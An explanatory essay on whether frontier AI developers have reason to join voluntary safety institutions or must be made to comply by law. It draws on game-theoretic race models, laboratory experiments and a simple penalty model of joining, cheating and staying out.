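# Voluntary adoption or mandated compliance: when AI developers have reason to join safety institutions

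## What is the difference between adopting safety rules and being made to comply with them?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence can adopt safety rules by choice, as several did when they pledged to test new models for dangerous abilities, or a government can make them comply by law. The written rules can be the same either way, but the difficulties differ. Because companies may lawfully ignore a voluntary scheme, it has to give them a reason to join. A law applies whether or not companies see a benefit in it, but a government still has to write it well and enforce it against companies that never agreed to it.

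### Developers and safety institutions

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people use for writing, programming and research. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

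A safety institution is any body or scheme that sets safety rules for developers and checks or supports their observance. The term covers some quite different things:

- A code of practice is a written set of commitments that companies sign. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models.
- A government testing institute examines models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does so under voluntary agreements with major developers, and its main concerns, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ExecutiveGov puts its tally at more than 40 evaluations, many of them on models that developers supplied with safeguards reduced or removed.
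- A private certifier inspects a company against a published standard and issues a certificate if the company passes.
- An industry association is a body that the companies run themselves. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Leading AI companies have the Frontier Model Forum.

### What the two terms mean

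Voluntary adoption means choosing to join a safety institution when staying out is lawful. Post hoc compliance means conforming to rules after an outside authority has imposed them. The distinction depends on whether the company could lawfully refuse and has little to do with enthusiasm. For example, a company may sign a code grudgingly because it expects legislation if too few companies sign. The prospect of legislation is a background threat, but the company has still adopted the rules voluntarily.

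Economists and policy scholars usually contrast a "voluntary programme" with "mandatory regulation", as Coglianese and Nash (2016) do in *Motivating Without Mandates*, their survey of environmental schemes. "Post hoc compliance" is not a standard term. Inaraja Vera (2025), in *Voluntary Regulation*, uses the title phrase for government initiatives that rely on persuasion. Names for individual schemes vary even more, and *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* lists charters, codes, accords, covenants and co-regulation among them. It is more helpful to classify schemes by who writes the terms, as both Coglianese and Nash and the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2000) do. In a public voluntary programme, the government sets the terms and invites firms to join. In a negotiated agreement, government and firms settle them together. In a unilateral commitment, a firm or its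 trade association writes its own, as AI developers do when they publish safety policies.

Post hoc compliance can also be confused with "ex post" measures. Lawyers and economists use "ex post" for what happens after harm, above all liability for damages. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) contrasts such measures with "ex ante" ones, which operate before any accident. The "post" in post hoc compliance means after the rule, not after an accident. A law that requires safety tests before release is therefore an ex ante measure, and a developer that runs the tests because the law requires them is complying post hoc.

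### From a free pledge to a full mandate

Few real schemes are purely voluntary or purely mandatory. In the loosest arrangement, a company pledges to do something and faces no penalty if it changes its mind. The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 were pledges of this kind. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates such commitments the weakest in design of the AI governance systems it compares. Developers revise them unilaterally, and no institution can compel a developer to delay or withdraw a model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made a similar complaint about earlier ethics principles, which were not binding and which outsiders could seldom check against a company's conduct.

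A pledge that a company makes voluntarily can become binding if breaking it carries a penalty. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* are a clear example. They govern a scheme that lets American companies receive personal data from Europe. In the document's words, the decision to enter is "entirely voluntary", but "effective compliance is compulsory" for companies that do. A company that enters must publicly declare that it will follow the principles. It must also fall under the powers of the Federal Trade Commission or a similar body, which can treat a broken promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. A company that later withdraws must keep protecting the data it has already received, or else return or delete them.

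A scheme can be voluntary and still bind the companies that join it. "Voluntary" means only that a company may stay out, but much argument about AI policy mistakenly takes it to mean "unenforceable".

Opt-in schemes backed by law are further along the scale. In these, a statute gives some advantage to companies that adopt a voluntary standard. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that Texas gives AI companies a legal defence, known as a safe harbour, if they follow the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST or another recognised one. The European code, by contrast, is tied to a mandatory law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, and a company that declines to sign must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance some other way. Voluntary standards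 can also take on legal weight without legislation, because American courts often accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Fryc illustrates this with negligence and product liability cases.

California's act requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The legislature's stated reason, in the text that AGORA reproduces, was that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The mandate still leaves developers a good deal of choice. The act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each developer define its own danger thresholds and safeguards. A developer may also choose to report incidents under a federal standard that the state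 has designated as equivalent, but failing to meet that standard then violates California law.

### Why safety does not simply pay for itself

If careful development were always the most profitable kind, safety institutions would be unnecessary. Companies do have commercial reasons to be careful, since accidents drive away customers and lead to lawsuits and regulatory action. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run and staff these companies care how their products affect others. Their analysis treats developers as pure profit-seekers only to see how bad things could get.

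However, testing and safety research cost money and take time. The time may matter more if the first company to market keeps an advantage, though Askell and colleagues concede that it may not, since late entrants sometimes do better. A careful developer will also occasionally have to forgo a lucrative product.

Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. AI companies could underspend by a lot. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, so they will not pay much extra for safety. A large enough disaster would also exceed anything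 the company could pay in damages, and others would bear the remaining losses.

Even within the market, an AI provider may not capture the full benefit of its safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Bargaining leaves the firms with part of the value of the extra safety, so the provider may spend less than would maximize the industry's total profit. The competing firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than that benchmark. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophes. Still, it gives reason to doubt that competition always reduces safety, since the effect depends a good deal on who gains from safety spending.

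### Two companies and a table

Competition is harmful when a developer can get ahead of a rival by being careless. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to cut corners. The table below shows illustrative profits in billions of dollars. Its layout follows a general table in Askell and colleagues, which uses letters instead of numbers.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
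|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 6 by being careful too and 8 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by being careful and 3 by cutting corners too. A earns 2 more by cutting corners in either case, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both were careful. This is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither company can gain by changing its own choice alone. The table counts only profits, so any harm to the public would be an additional loss.

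With these payoffs, no amount of reassurance from B would make being careful the better choice for A. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. A's average payoff is 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p if it is careful and 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p if it cuts corners. Cutting corners is better by 2 whatever the value of p.

Trust starts to matter if angry customers or lawsuits reduce the reward for being the only one to cut corners from 8 to 5. Cutting corners then earns A an average of 3 + 2p, and being careful is the better choice whenever p is above two-thirds. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium, but mutual carelessness remains one too, and the companies' expectations of each other determine which they reach. Askell and colleagues identify other changes that also encourage care: larger gains when everyone is careful, smaller losses for a company that is careful alone, and heavier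 losses when nobody is careful.

AI developers may already face heavy shared losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, citing the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. It still predicts that developers will take too little care, because a company that skimps on safety keeps the savings while its competitors bear most of the losses.

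The table also gives each company a single, final decision, whereas real rivals watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously vary their speed of development while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the firms hold back so that safety can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. The table's bleak result therefore fits only some conditions, and firms that fear disaster enough may restrain themselves without an institution.

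### Joining, and then keeping the rules

We can return to the original table and add a safety institution whose members promise to be careful. B has joined and keeps its word. A's outside option, the payoff it can expect if it does not join, is 8, while joining and keeping the rules would bring it only 6.

A will join willingly only if joining and keeping the rules is worth at least as much to it as its outside option. This is the participation condition, which economists also call "individual rationality". Here, joining is worth 2 less than the outside option. If A stays out, B's caution still makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, so A is a free rider, a developer that benefits from others' safety efforts without contributing.

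The institution might persuade A to join by offering a member-only benefit. If the benefit is worth 3, A gets 9 from honest membership and 8 from staying outside, so it joins. But A could get 11 by joining and secretly breaking the rules. A separate compliance condition therefore requires that keeping the rules be worth at least as much to a member as secretly breaking them. To meet it, the penalty must average at least 2 across all cheats, caught or not, so if inspectors catch half of them, each penalty must be at least 4. Making the benefit bigger would not help, because undetected cheats receive it too.

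Participation and compliance both matter because, according to Coglianese and Nash, the total effect of a voluntary programme depends on how many firms take part and how much each one changes. A mandate removes the legal option of staying out, and so most of the participation problem, although a company may still move to another country or leave the market. The compliance problem remains, because a developer can secretly break rules whether they are mandatory or voluntary, so someone must be able to detect violations.

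## Why might rules that developers choose work better than rules imposed on them?

A mandate mostly solves the problem of getting developers to participate, so the case for leaving them the choice depends on imposed rules being worse in some other way. Critics of mandates usually argue that regulators know too little to write good rules and revise them too slowly, that early rules forbid harmless work, and that companies follow imposed rules grudgingly.

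### What regulators do not know

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private standards for AI, which are voluntary specifications that companies, engineers and other interested parties agree on in bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. They argue largely from developers' expertise. The people who build AI systems see the failures first and can try out remedies. Governments struggle to hire such people because private employers pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. A few generalists would not be enough anyway, because someone who understands medical AI may know little about self-driving cars.

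A regulator that writes a detailed rule without enough knowledge imposes its mistakes on everyone. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let law enforcement read protected messages. It abandoned the chip within a few years, partly because a researcher had found serious flaws in it. Private standards, by contrast, have to compete for users. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. If a regulator had made Bluetooth compulsory early on, it would have locked in the weaker technology.

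A government could instead set a target and let companies decide how to meet it. That works for air pollution, where inspectors can measure emissions. Mueller and Yoo doubt that it would work for AI, whose risks are varied and hard to reduce to a number. They also worry that small companies would face penalties without knowing how to avoid them.

Even if developers know enough to write better rules, it does not follow that obeying them should be optional. A legislature can make companies follow rules that better-informed people wrote, as California does by requiring each large frontier developer to comply with the developer's own framework. Governments can also learn. Developers already give CAISI, the American testing centre, models with reduced safeguards to examine, so the argument that officials know too little about developers' work is weaker than it was.

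Mueller and Yoo concede that large companies may shape a standard to raise their smaller rivals' costs, or to benefit the industry at the public's expense, and that less technical participants may not notice. Big companies employ full-time standards specialists, while civil society groups often cannot afford to take part. Mueller and Yoo reply that industry captures regulators too, and that chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and so check one another. They also suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, so that industry cannot outvote the rest. Their argument about competing interests seems weaker for extreme risks, since chipmakers and model developers may both profit from faster releases.

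### How quickly rules can change

Imposed rules can become outdated as AI changes. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve a particular use. Then ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything, gained 100 million users within two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft. Mueller and Yoo see the same weakness in rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's threshold for "systemic risk" is 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used 10^26. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with considerably less training computation. Newer techniques also shift computation from training to when a model answers a question, which makes training computation a poorer guide to ability. California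 nevertheless used the 10^26 threshold in the act it passed in 2025.

Standards bodies can move faster because they need no new legislation and courts are less likely to delay them. But they can still be slow. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, grew so frustrated with the pace of one internet standards body that he founded another. A body that speeds up by taking majority votes or shortening its comment periods tends to shut out the participants with the fewest resources.

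Hurrying can also produce a bad standard. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization designed a complete architecture for computer networks in advance, with the support of many governments. It lost to the simpler internet protocols, which engineers had tested in use before approving. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards should usually follow working practice. For safety rules, however, waiting to find out which precautions work may expose the public to danger. Speed is also a drawback when companies write their own rules, because they can weaken a rule as quickly as they can improve it.

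### A race with a risk of disaster

The complaint that early rules forbid harmless work is easiest to examine in a model. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes two developers racing to dominate a market. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (SAFE), which costs c and moves it one step forward, or ignores them (UNSAFE), which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The developers also split an income b every round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete W steps wins a large prize B, or they share it if they finish together. A developer that ignores precautions throughout has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

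The main simulations use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. Payoffs are averages per round. Two safe developers finish in 100 rounds and split the prize, which gives each 50 a round. Each also receives 2 in income and pays 1 for precautions, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. With its income of 2.4, it earns 152.4 if it escapes disaster. The safe developer receives 1.6 in income and pays 1 for precautions, which leaves 0.6. Two unsafe developers each earn 75 from the prize and 2 in income, for a total of 77, if they escape disaster.

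| Average payoff per round to A | B is SAFE | B is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **A is SAFE** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **A is UNSAFE** | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 77 × (1 − p_r) |

The two developers would be better off if both were safe when 51 exceeds 77(1 − p_r), which happens once the risk passes about 0.34. If the prize is so large that the other amounts hardly matter, the condition is B/2W > (1 − p_r)sB/2W. This simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s, or p_r > 0.33 when s is 1.5.

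Han and colleagues model what developers will actually do using evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing well. Their simulated population has 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. In a large population, the behaviour that spreads more easily is the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. SAFE earns more when 51 + 0.6 exceeds (152.4 + 77)(1 − p_r), so the risk p_r must be above about 0.78. The general formula for a very large prize, p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), also gives 0.78.

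These two thresholds divide the possible races into three zones:

- In the low-risk zone, below about 0.33, developers choose to be unsafe and are jointly better off for it.
- In the dilemma zone, between about 0.33 and 0.78, they would be better off if both were safe but choose to be unsafe.
- In the high-risk zone, above about 0.78, they choose to be safe and are better off for it.

At a risk of 0.5, for example, a developer with a safe rival expects a payoff of 76.2 if it is unsafe and 51 if it is safe. With an unsafe rival, it expects 38.5 if it is unsafe and 0.6 if it is safe. Both developers therefore ignore precautions and get 38.5 each, although they would get 51 each if both were safe. The two companies in the earlier table face the same problem. Developers need help to reach the better result only in this zone.

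### The harm in punishing all unsafe work

Suppose a regulator slows every unsafe developer by one step per round, from 1.5 to 0.5. Being unsafe is now slower than being safe, so it has no advantage at any level of risk. This solves the problem in the dilemma zone but does damage in the low-risk zone. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers would each expect a payoff of 69.3 without the penalty. With it, they act safely and expect 51 each, losing about a quarter of their payoff to avoid a risk that was worth taking. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They also try a penalty of half a step, which does less harm at low risk but leaves more unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

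Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found a similar problem when developers punish each other, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If punishing a rival brings both companies to a standstill and the prize is large enough, safe conduct prevails once the risk passes 1 − 1/s, which is where the developers would want it to. Over-regulation occurs when punishment does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the target. Rewards for safe developers did not cause over-regulation in the cases they examined.

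Regulators often have to decide on a penalty for a new technology without knowing whether it falls in the low-risk zone, where they could leave it alone. The dangers may become clear only after many people have adopted the technology, when it is hard to control.

### A pledge that binds only those who make it

The solution that Han and colleagues propose is to let developers pledge to be safe before the race begins. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that breaks it suffers a penalty, while one that refuses to pledge may ignore precautions freely. The model has five strategies, whose labels combine safe (AS) or unsafe (AU) conduct with being in or out of the pledge:

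- AS-in pledges, and is safe if the rival pledges too. Otherwise it is unsafe. It never punishes anyone.
- AS-out refuses to pledge but is always safe.
- AU-in pledges and then cheats by being unsafe.
- AU-out refuses to pledge and is openly unsafe.
- PS acts like AS-in but also punishes a partner that breaks the pledge.

Comparing PS with AU-out shows why the pledge works. When a PS developer meets an AU-out developer, there is no pledge, so both are unsafe and each expects 77(1 − p_r), the same as when two AU-out developers meet. Two PS developers are both safe and earn 51 each, less any cost of making the pledge. So PS does better than AU-out only if 51 exceeds 77(1 − p_r), which is also the condition for safe conduct to be better for both developers. Pledging should therefore spread when the risk is above about 0.34, and refusing should spread when it is below. The regulator does not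 need to know the risk, because developers choose whether to pledge based on their own payoffs.

Cheats are a problem only if punishment is weak or slows the punisher too much. With peer punishment, a PS developer slows the cheat down but also loses some speed itself. In one version of the model, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 steps to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins the race. In another, the punisher loses a full step and stops moving, while the cheat keeps advancing slowly and wins. With institutional punishment, an outside body slows the cheat down, so the honest developer loses no speed and the PS strategy is unnecessary.

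The simulations match this reasoning fairly well. AU-out is the most common strategy in the low-risk zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out in the upper part of the dilemma zone and in the high-risk zone. Some cheats survive where punishment is inefficient.

Han and colleagues compare these results with a version in which nobody can opt out, so every unsafe developer can be punished. When punishing slows the punisher only a little and the punished developer a lot, the compulsory version suppresses beneficial unsafe work in much of the low-risk zone. When it slows both equally, unsafe conduct remains common in much of the dilemma zone. The pledge does better in both situations. At a risk of 0.6, it reduces unsafe conduct for most combinations of these two effects, while at 0.75 and 0.9 safe conduct prevails with or without the pledge. Results are similar when an institution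 does the punishing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) shows the same pattern across a range of speeds and risks.

These results do not support pledges that a company can break without penalty. Companies choose whether to join the scheme, but those that join and then break their commitments face sanctions, which Han and colleagues regard as essential.

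### What the result depends on

The pledge works so well because pledgers stop being safe when a rival refuses to join. At a risk of 0.5, a pledger that stayed safe against an unsafe refuser would earn 0.6, while the refuser could expect 76.2. Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a variant where players are safe with or without a pledge. Still, given these payoffs, it is hard to see how pledging could spread through the lower part of the dilemma zone unless some pledgers retaliated. A real company might be unwilling to drop its precautions just because a competitor refused to pledge. Its staff might object, and it could be liable for the consequences. We probably wouldn't want it to retaliate either.

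The pledges are also between pairs of developers, so a single refusal cancels the agreement. With five companies, four could pledge while the fifth raced ahead, and the four would have to decide whether to keep the agreement without it. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave much the same but leave group pledges to future work. However, one of their earlier findings is that the high-risk zone disappears as the number of racers grows, so developers no longer choose safety on their own even when the danger is extreme.

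Counting payoffs per round gives two unsafe developers credit for finishing early, as though they could go straight on to another race. If we count the total from one race instead, two safe developers earn 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones earn about 5,133 each if they escape disaster. Being unsafe is then jointly better only when the risk is below about 0.6%, so the low-risk zone almost vanishes. The right way of counting depends on how much an earlier arrival is worth. A cure that comes a year sooner saves lives, but the benefit of getting a slightly better chatbot three months sooner is less clear.

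Finally, the simulated developers learn which strategies work best by copying one another over many races, some of which end in disaster. A company about to release a new kind of system has no such record to learn from. It may understand the technology better than a regulator does and still have little idea of the risk.

### If the disaster strikes everyone

In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, defend this choice by arguing that the risks of such a race fall more on individual developers or users than on society as a whole. That may be reasonable for a faulty product, but it is plainly wrong for the catastrophes many people fear from frontier AI, such as a biological attack carried out with its help.

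If the disaster also ruins the rival developer, little changes. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the race and has only 0.6 a round left to lose, and the temptation to be unsafe is the same as before.

Harm to the public matters far more. If a disaster costs the public ten times what the two unsafe developers would have earned together (1,540 on the table's scale), an unsafe race is worth 154(1 − p_r) − 1,540p_r to everyone combined, and a safe race is worth 102. The unsafe race is better only if the risk is below about 3%. But the developers do not bear the public's losses, so they keep refusing to pledge until the risk reaches about 34%. Between 3% and 34%, they are openly and lawfully unsafe, and the pledge does not stop them.

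At a risk of 10%, where punishing all unsafe work looked wasteful, an unsafe race is now worth about −15 in total, so a blanket penalty that replaced it with a safe race would do a great deal of good. The over-regulation argument therefore reverses when most of the harm falls on outsiders. A regulator no longer needs a precise estimate of the risk and only has to know that it is more than a few per cent.

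Pledges can still help when the risk is high enough that developers prefer mutual safety, and a blanket rule can still be wasteful for work whose failures mainly hurt the company responsible. Liability could also bring developers' calculations closer to the public's, since a company that expected to pay for the full damage would want to pledge at a risk of about 3% too. This works only if the company can afford to pay for the damage.

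### Do people keep chosen rules more willingly?

The remaining argument for letting developers choose their rules is psychological. Mueller and Yoo suggest that companies that help write a standard are more likely to accept it and to go beyond superficial compliance. Economists have tested a related idea in the laboratory, where they can impose a rule on one group and let another group choose the same rule.

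In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 participants, in seven groups of twelve, choose between two communities. Members of either community could pay money into a common pot. The experimenters increased the pot by a fixed percentage and divided it equally among the members, including those who had paid nothing. In earlier experiments of this kind, contributions had fallen almost to zero. Members of one community could also punish or reward each other. Most participants avoided that community at first. But according to the study's abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes in *Punish or Perish?*, the entire population gradually moved there and cooperated strongly.

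This is good evidence that people will choose to live under sanctions once they see that they benefit. It is weaker evidence that choosing a rule makes people keep it, because the sanctions themselves could explain the cooperation. The experiment also favored joining more than an AI race would. Each community shared its pot only among its own members, so people who stayed out got none of the benefits of its cooperation. In an AI race, a developer that stays out still gains from its rivals' caution.

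To isolate the effect of choosing a rule, we need to compare people who chose it with people who had the same rule imposed on them. But a group that votes for fines may contain more people who were willing to cooperate anyway. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) addressed this problem with an experiment based on the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game shown in the earlier table of two companies. Some groups voted for a policy that encouraged cooperation, while others had it imposed on them. The experimenters accounted for how people had voted, to separate the effect of choosing the policy from the effect of who had voted for it. Even after this correction, cooperation rose more when participants had chosen the policy democratically.

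*The Democracy Effect*, a later study, confirmed the result with a different statistical method, which weights each type of voter by how common that type is in the whole population instead of looking only at groups where one side won. The same method showed no effect of voting in a second experiment, in which participants did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. A plausible explanation is that a vote reassures people about what others will do. If I know that most of my group wanted cooperation, I have more reason to risk cooperating, but that reassurance doesn't help when my pay depends only on my own work.

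If that is right, the effect could well matter to AI developers, whose profits depend heavily on what their rivals do. But it does not particularly favour voluntary adoption, because these experiments compare two ways of arriving at a binding rule, and the losing minority in a democratic vote has to obey too. They give a government reason to consult developers, or even let them vote on a rule, before making it compulsory for all. A company that can decline to join has a different kind of choice, which Dal Bó and colleagues did not test.

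### How people behave in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could also suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

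These rules gave participants good reason to want mutual caution when the risk was high. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Yet from the second round on, participants made unsafe moves 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two groups.

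Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, played less safely than the other two in a simple comparison of averages.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. If the rival had just made an unsafe move, the odds that a participant would do the same in the next round roughly doubled. The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Participants who were behind tended to play less safely, but in the full analysis this held mainly when both players had just made safe moves, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. Both patterns come from analyses that the experimenters had not planned in advance, and neither establishes cause and effect.

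This experiment included no pledges or fines, so it did not test whether chosen rules work better than imposed ones. People do seem to respond to what their rivals do, so a credible promise from a rival might well calm a race. In the model, pledges work without a well-informed regulator because developers join when the risk is high and refuse when it is low. But participants who knew the exact risk behaved almost the same at 60% as at 90%. If companies are similarly insensitive, their decisions to join will not track the risk as closely as the model predicts.

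### From participants to companies

Laboratory participants are usually students, but those in the race experiment were members of the public with an average age of 28, and 44% of them were South African. Frontier developers employ analysts who can work out the odds, and they have billions of dollars at stake instead of a few pounds. They also compete publicly with several rivals for years and have reputations to protect. We might expect them to pay more attention to the size of a risk than someone spending twenty minutes on an online experiment, but they could also feel much more pressure to keep up with their rivals.

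AI models are not good substitutes for human participants either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. The models differed widely in how they responded to rivals. Some could reproduce the rules but failed to track the state of the game, and changing the required answer format could change their choices.

The experiments are most useful as evidence that a mechanism can exist, such as people copying a careless rival or cooperating more after a vote. They are weak evidence of how strong it would be among companies, especially for the idea that people follow rules more willingly when they chose them. Participants in the laboratory must themselves follow the rules they vote for. In a company, executives decide to sign a voluntary code, but the engineers who do the testing, often under a deadline, may have had no more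 say in it than in a law.

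## When is it in one developer's interest to join and then keep the rules?

A developer that can legally ignore a safety institution has three options: stay out, join and keep the rules, or join and secretly break them. The earlier example of developers A and B assumed that inspectors never punish an honest member by mistake. Real inspectors sometimes make this mistake, which limits how far an institution can rely on heavy penalties.

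### The payoffs from joining, cheating and staying out

Let staying out be worth 0, so every other payoff is a gain or loss relative to staying out. The benefits of membership are worth V to the developer. V may depend on who else joins, but we treat it as fixed for now.

Keeping the rules costs C, which includes the wages and computing time spent on safety work and the business lost to less careful rivals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that would fall behind its rivals if it alone let critics try to reproduce its safety findings.

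An honest member also faces a probability p_h that the institution will wrongly punish it. The punishment costs it F, whether through a fine, bad publicity or the loss of a licence. A cheat saves C and gains a further G, perhaps by releasing a model earlier. It spends H on hiding the violation and faces punishment with probability p_c. The three payoffs are therefore:

- Join and keep the rules: V − C − p_h·F
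- Join and cheat: V + G − H − p_c·F
- Stay out: 0

Honest membership meets the participation condition if V − C − p_h·F ≥ 0. Rearranging gives a maximum penalty:

F ≤ (V − C)/p_h

It meets the compliance condition if V − C − p_h·F ≥ V + G − H − p_c·F. V appears on both sides and cancels out. As long as inspectors are more likely to punish a cheat than an honest member, the rest gives a minimum penalty:

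F ≥ (G + C − H)/(p_c − p_h)

A developer will join and keep the rules only if F lies between these two values. If F is below the minimum, the developer does better by cheating, and if F is above the maximum, it would rather stay out than risk being wrongly punished.

### A penalty can be too small or too large

In an illustrative model that an amateur posted online in August 2026, membership is worth 0.48 and keeping the rules costs 0.20, in units that could be billions of euros. Cheating brings an extra 0.35 and costs 0.10 to hide. Inspectors punish half of all cheats and 6% of honest members. These numbers are not estimates for any real company, but they show how the conditions interact.

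The minimum penalty is (0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.06), or about 1.02. The maximum is (0.48 − 0.20)/0.06, or about 4.67. The table shows what the developer would do at three penalties.

| Penalty F | Join and keep the rules | Join and cheat | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0 | Cheat |
| 2 | 0.16 | −0.27 | 0 | Keep the rules |
| 5 | −0.02 | −1.77 | 0 | Stay out |

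The developer still joins when the penalty is smallest. A lenient scheme can therefore have many members but little effect on safety, so the number of members is poor evidence that it works.

Many voluntary schemes have no stronger sanction than expulsion. In this example, an expelled developer would lose at most the 0.48 that membership is worth, which is less than half the minimum penalty. The threat of expulsion could keep the developer to the rules only if membership were worth at least 1.02. Otherwise the institution needs another sanction, such as a fine that members accept by contract, or a regulator that treats a broken promise as deception.

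The cost of keeping the rules, C, affects both limits because a higher cost makes membership less attractive and cheating more attractive. Lowering it is one of the few changes that help at both ends of the acceptable range. If clearer rules or shared testing tools cut C from 0.20 to 0.10, the range would widen to between 0.80 and 6.33.

The model assumes that the developer cares only about average payoffs. A company that a single penalty could ruin would probably give a wrongful punishment more weight than its probability alone justifies, and would refuse to join at some penalties below 4.67.

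### Why better detection is safer than bigger fines

If the institution finds that members are cheating, it could raise the penalty, but honest members would then lose more whenever inspectors make a mistake. If it instead catches 75% of cheats, up from 50%, the minimum penalty falls from 1.02 to 0.65 and the maximum stays at 4.67. Honest members lose nothing from this change, provided inspectors do not also make more mistakes.

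An inspector who treats every irregularity as a violation will catch more cheats but also punish more honest members. If the institution punishes 75% of cheats and 30% of honest members, the penalty must be at least 1.00 to deter cheating but at most 0.93 for joining to remain worthwhile, so no penalty can do both.

We can find the general requirement by setting the minimum penalty no higher than the maximum. An acceptable penalty exists only if

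p_c/p_h ≥ (V + G − H)/(V − C)

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.73/0.28, or about 2.6, so a cheat must be at least 2.6 times as likely to be punished as an honest member. If a cheat has a 50% chance of punishment and an honest member 6%, the ratio is 8.3, well above the minimum. With chances of 75% and 30%, it is 2.5, which is just too low. The required ratio rises as membership becomes less valuable, so a scheme that offers members little has to be better at telling cheats from honest members.

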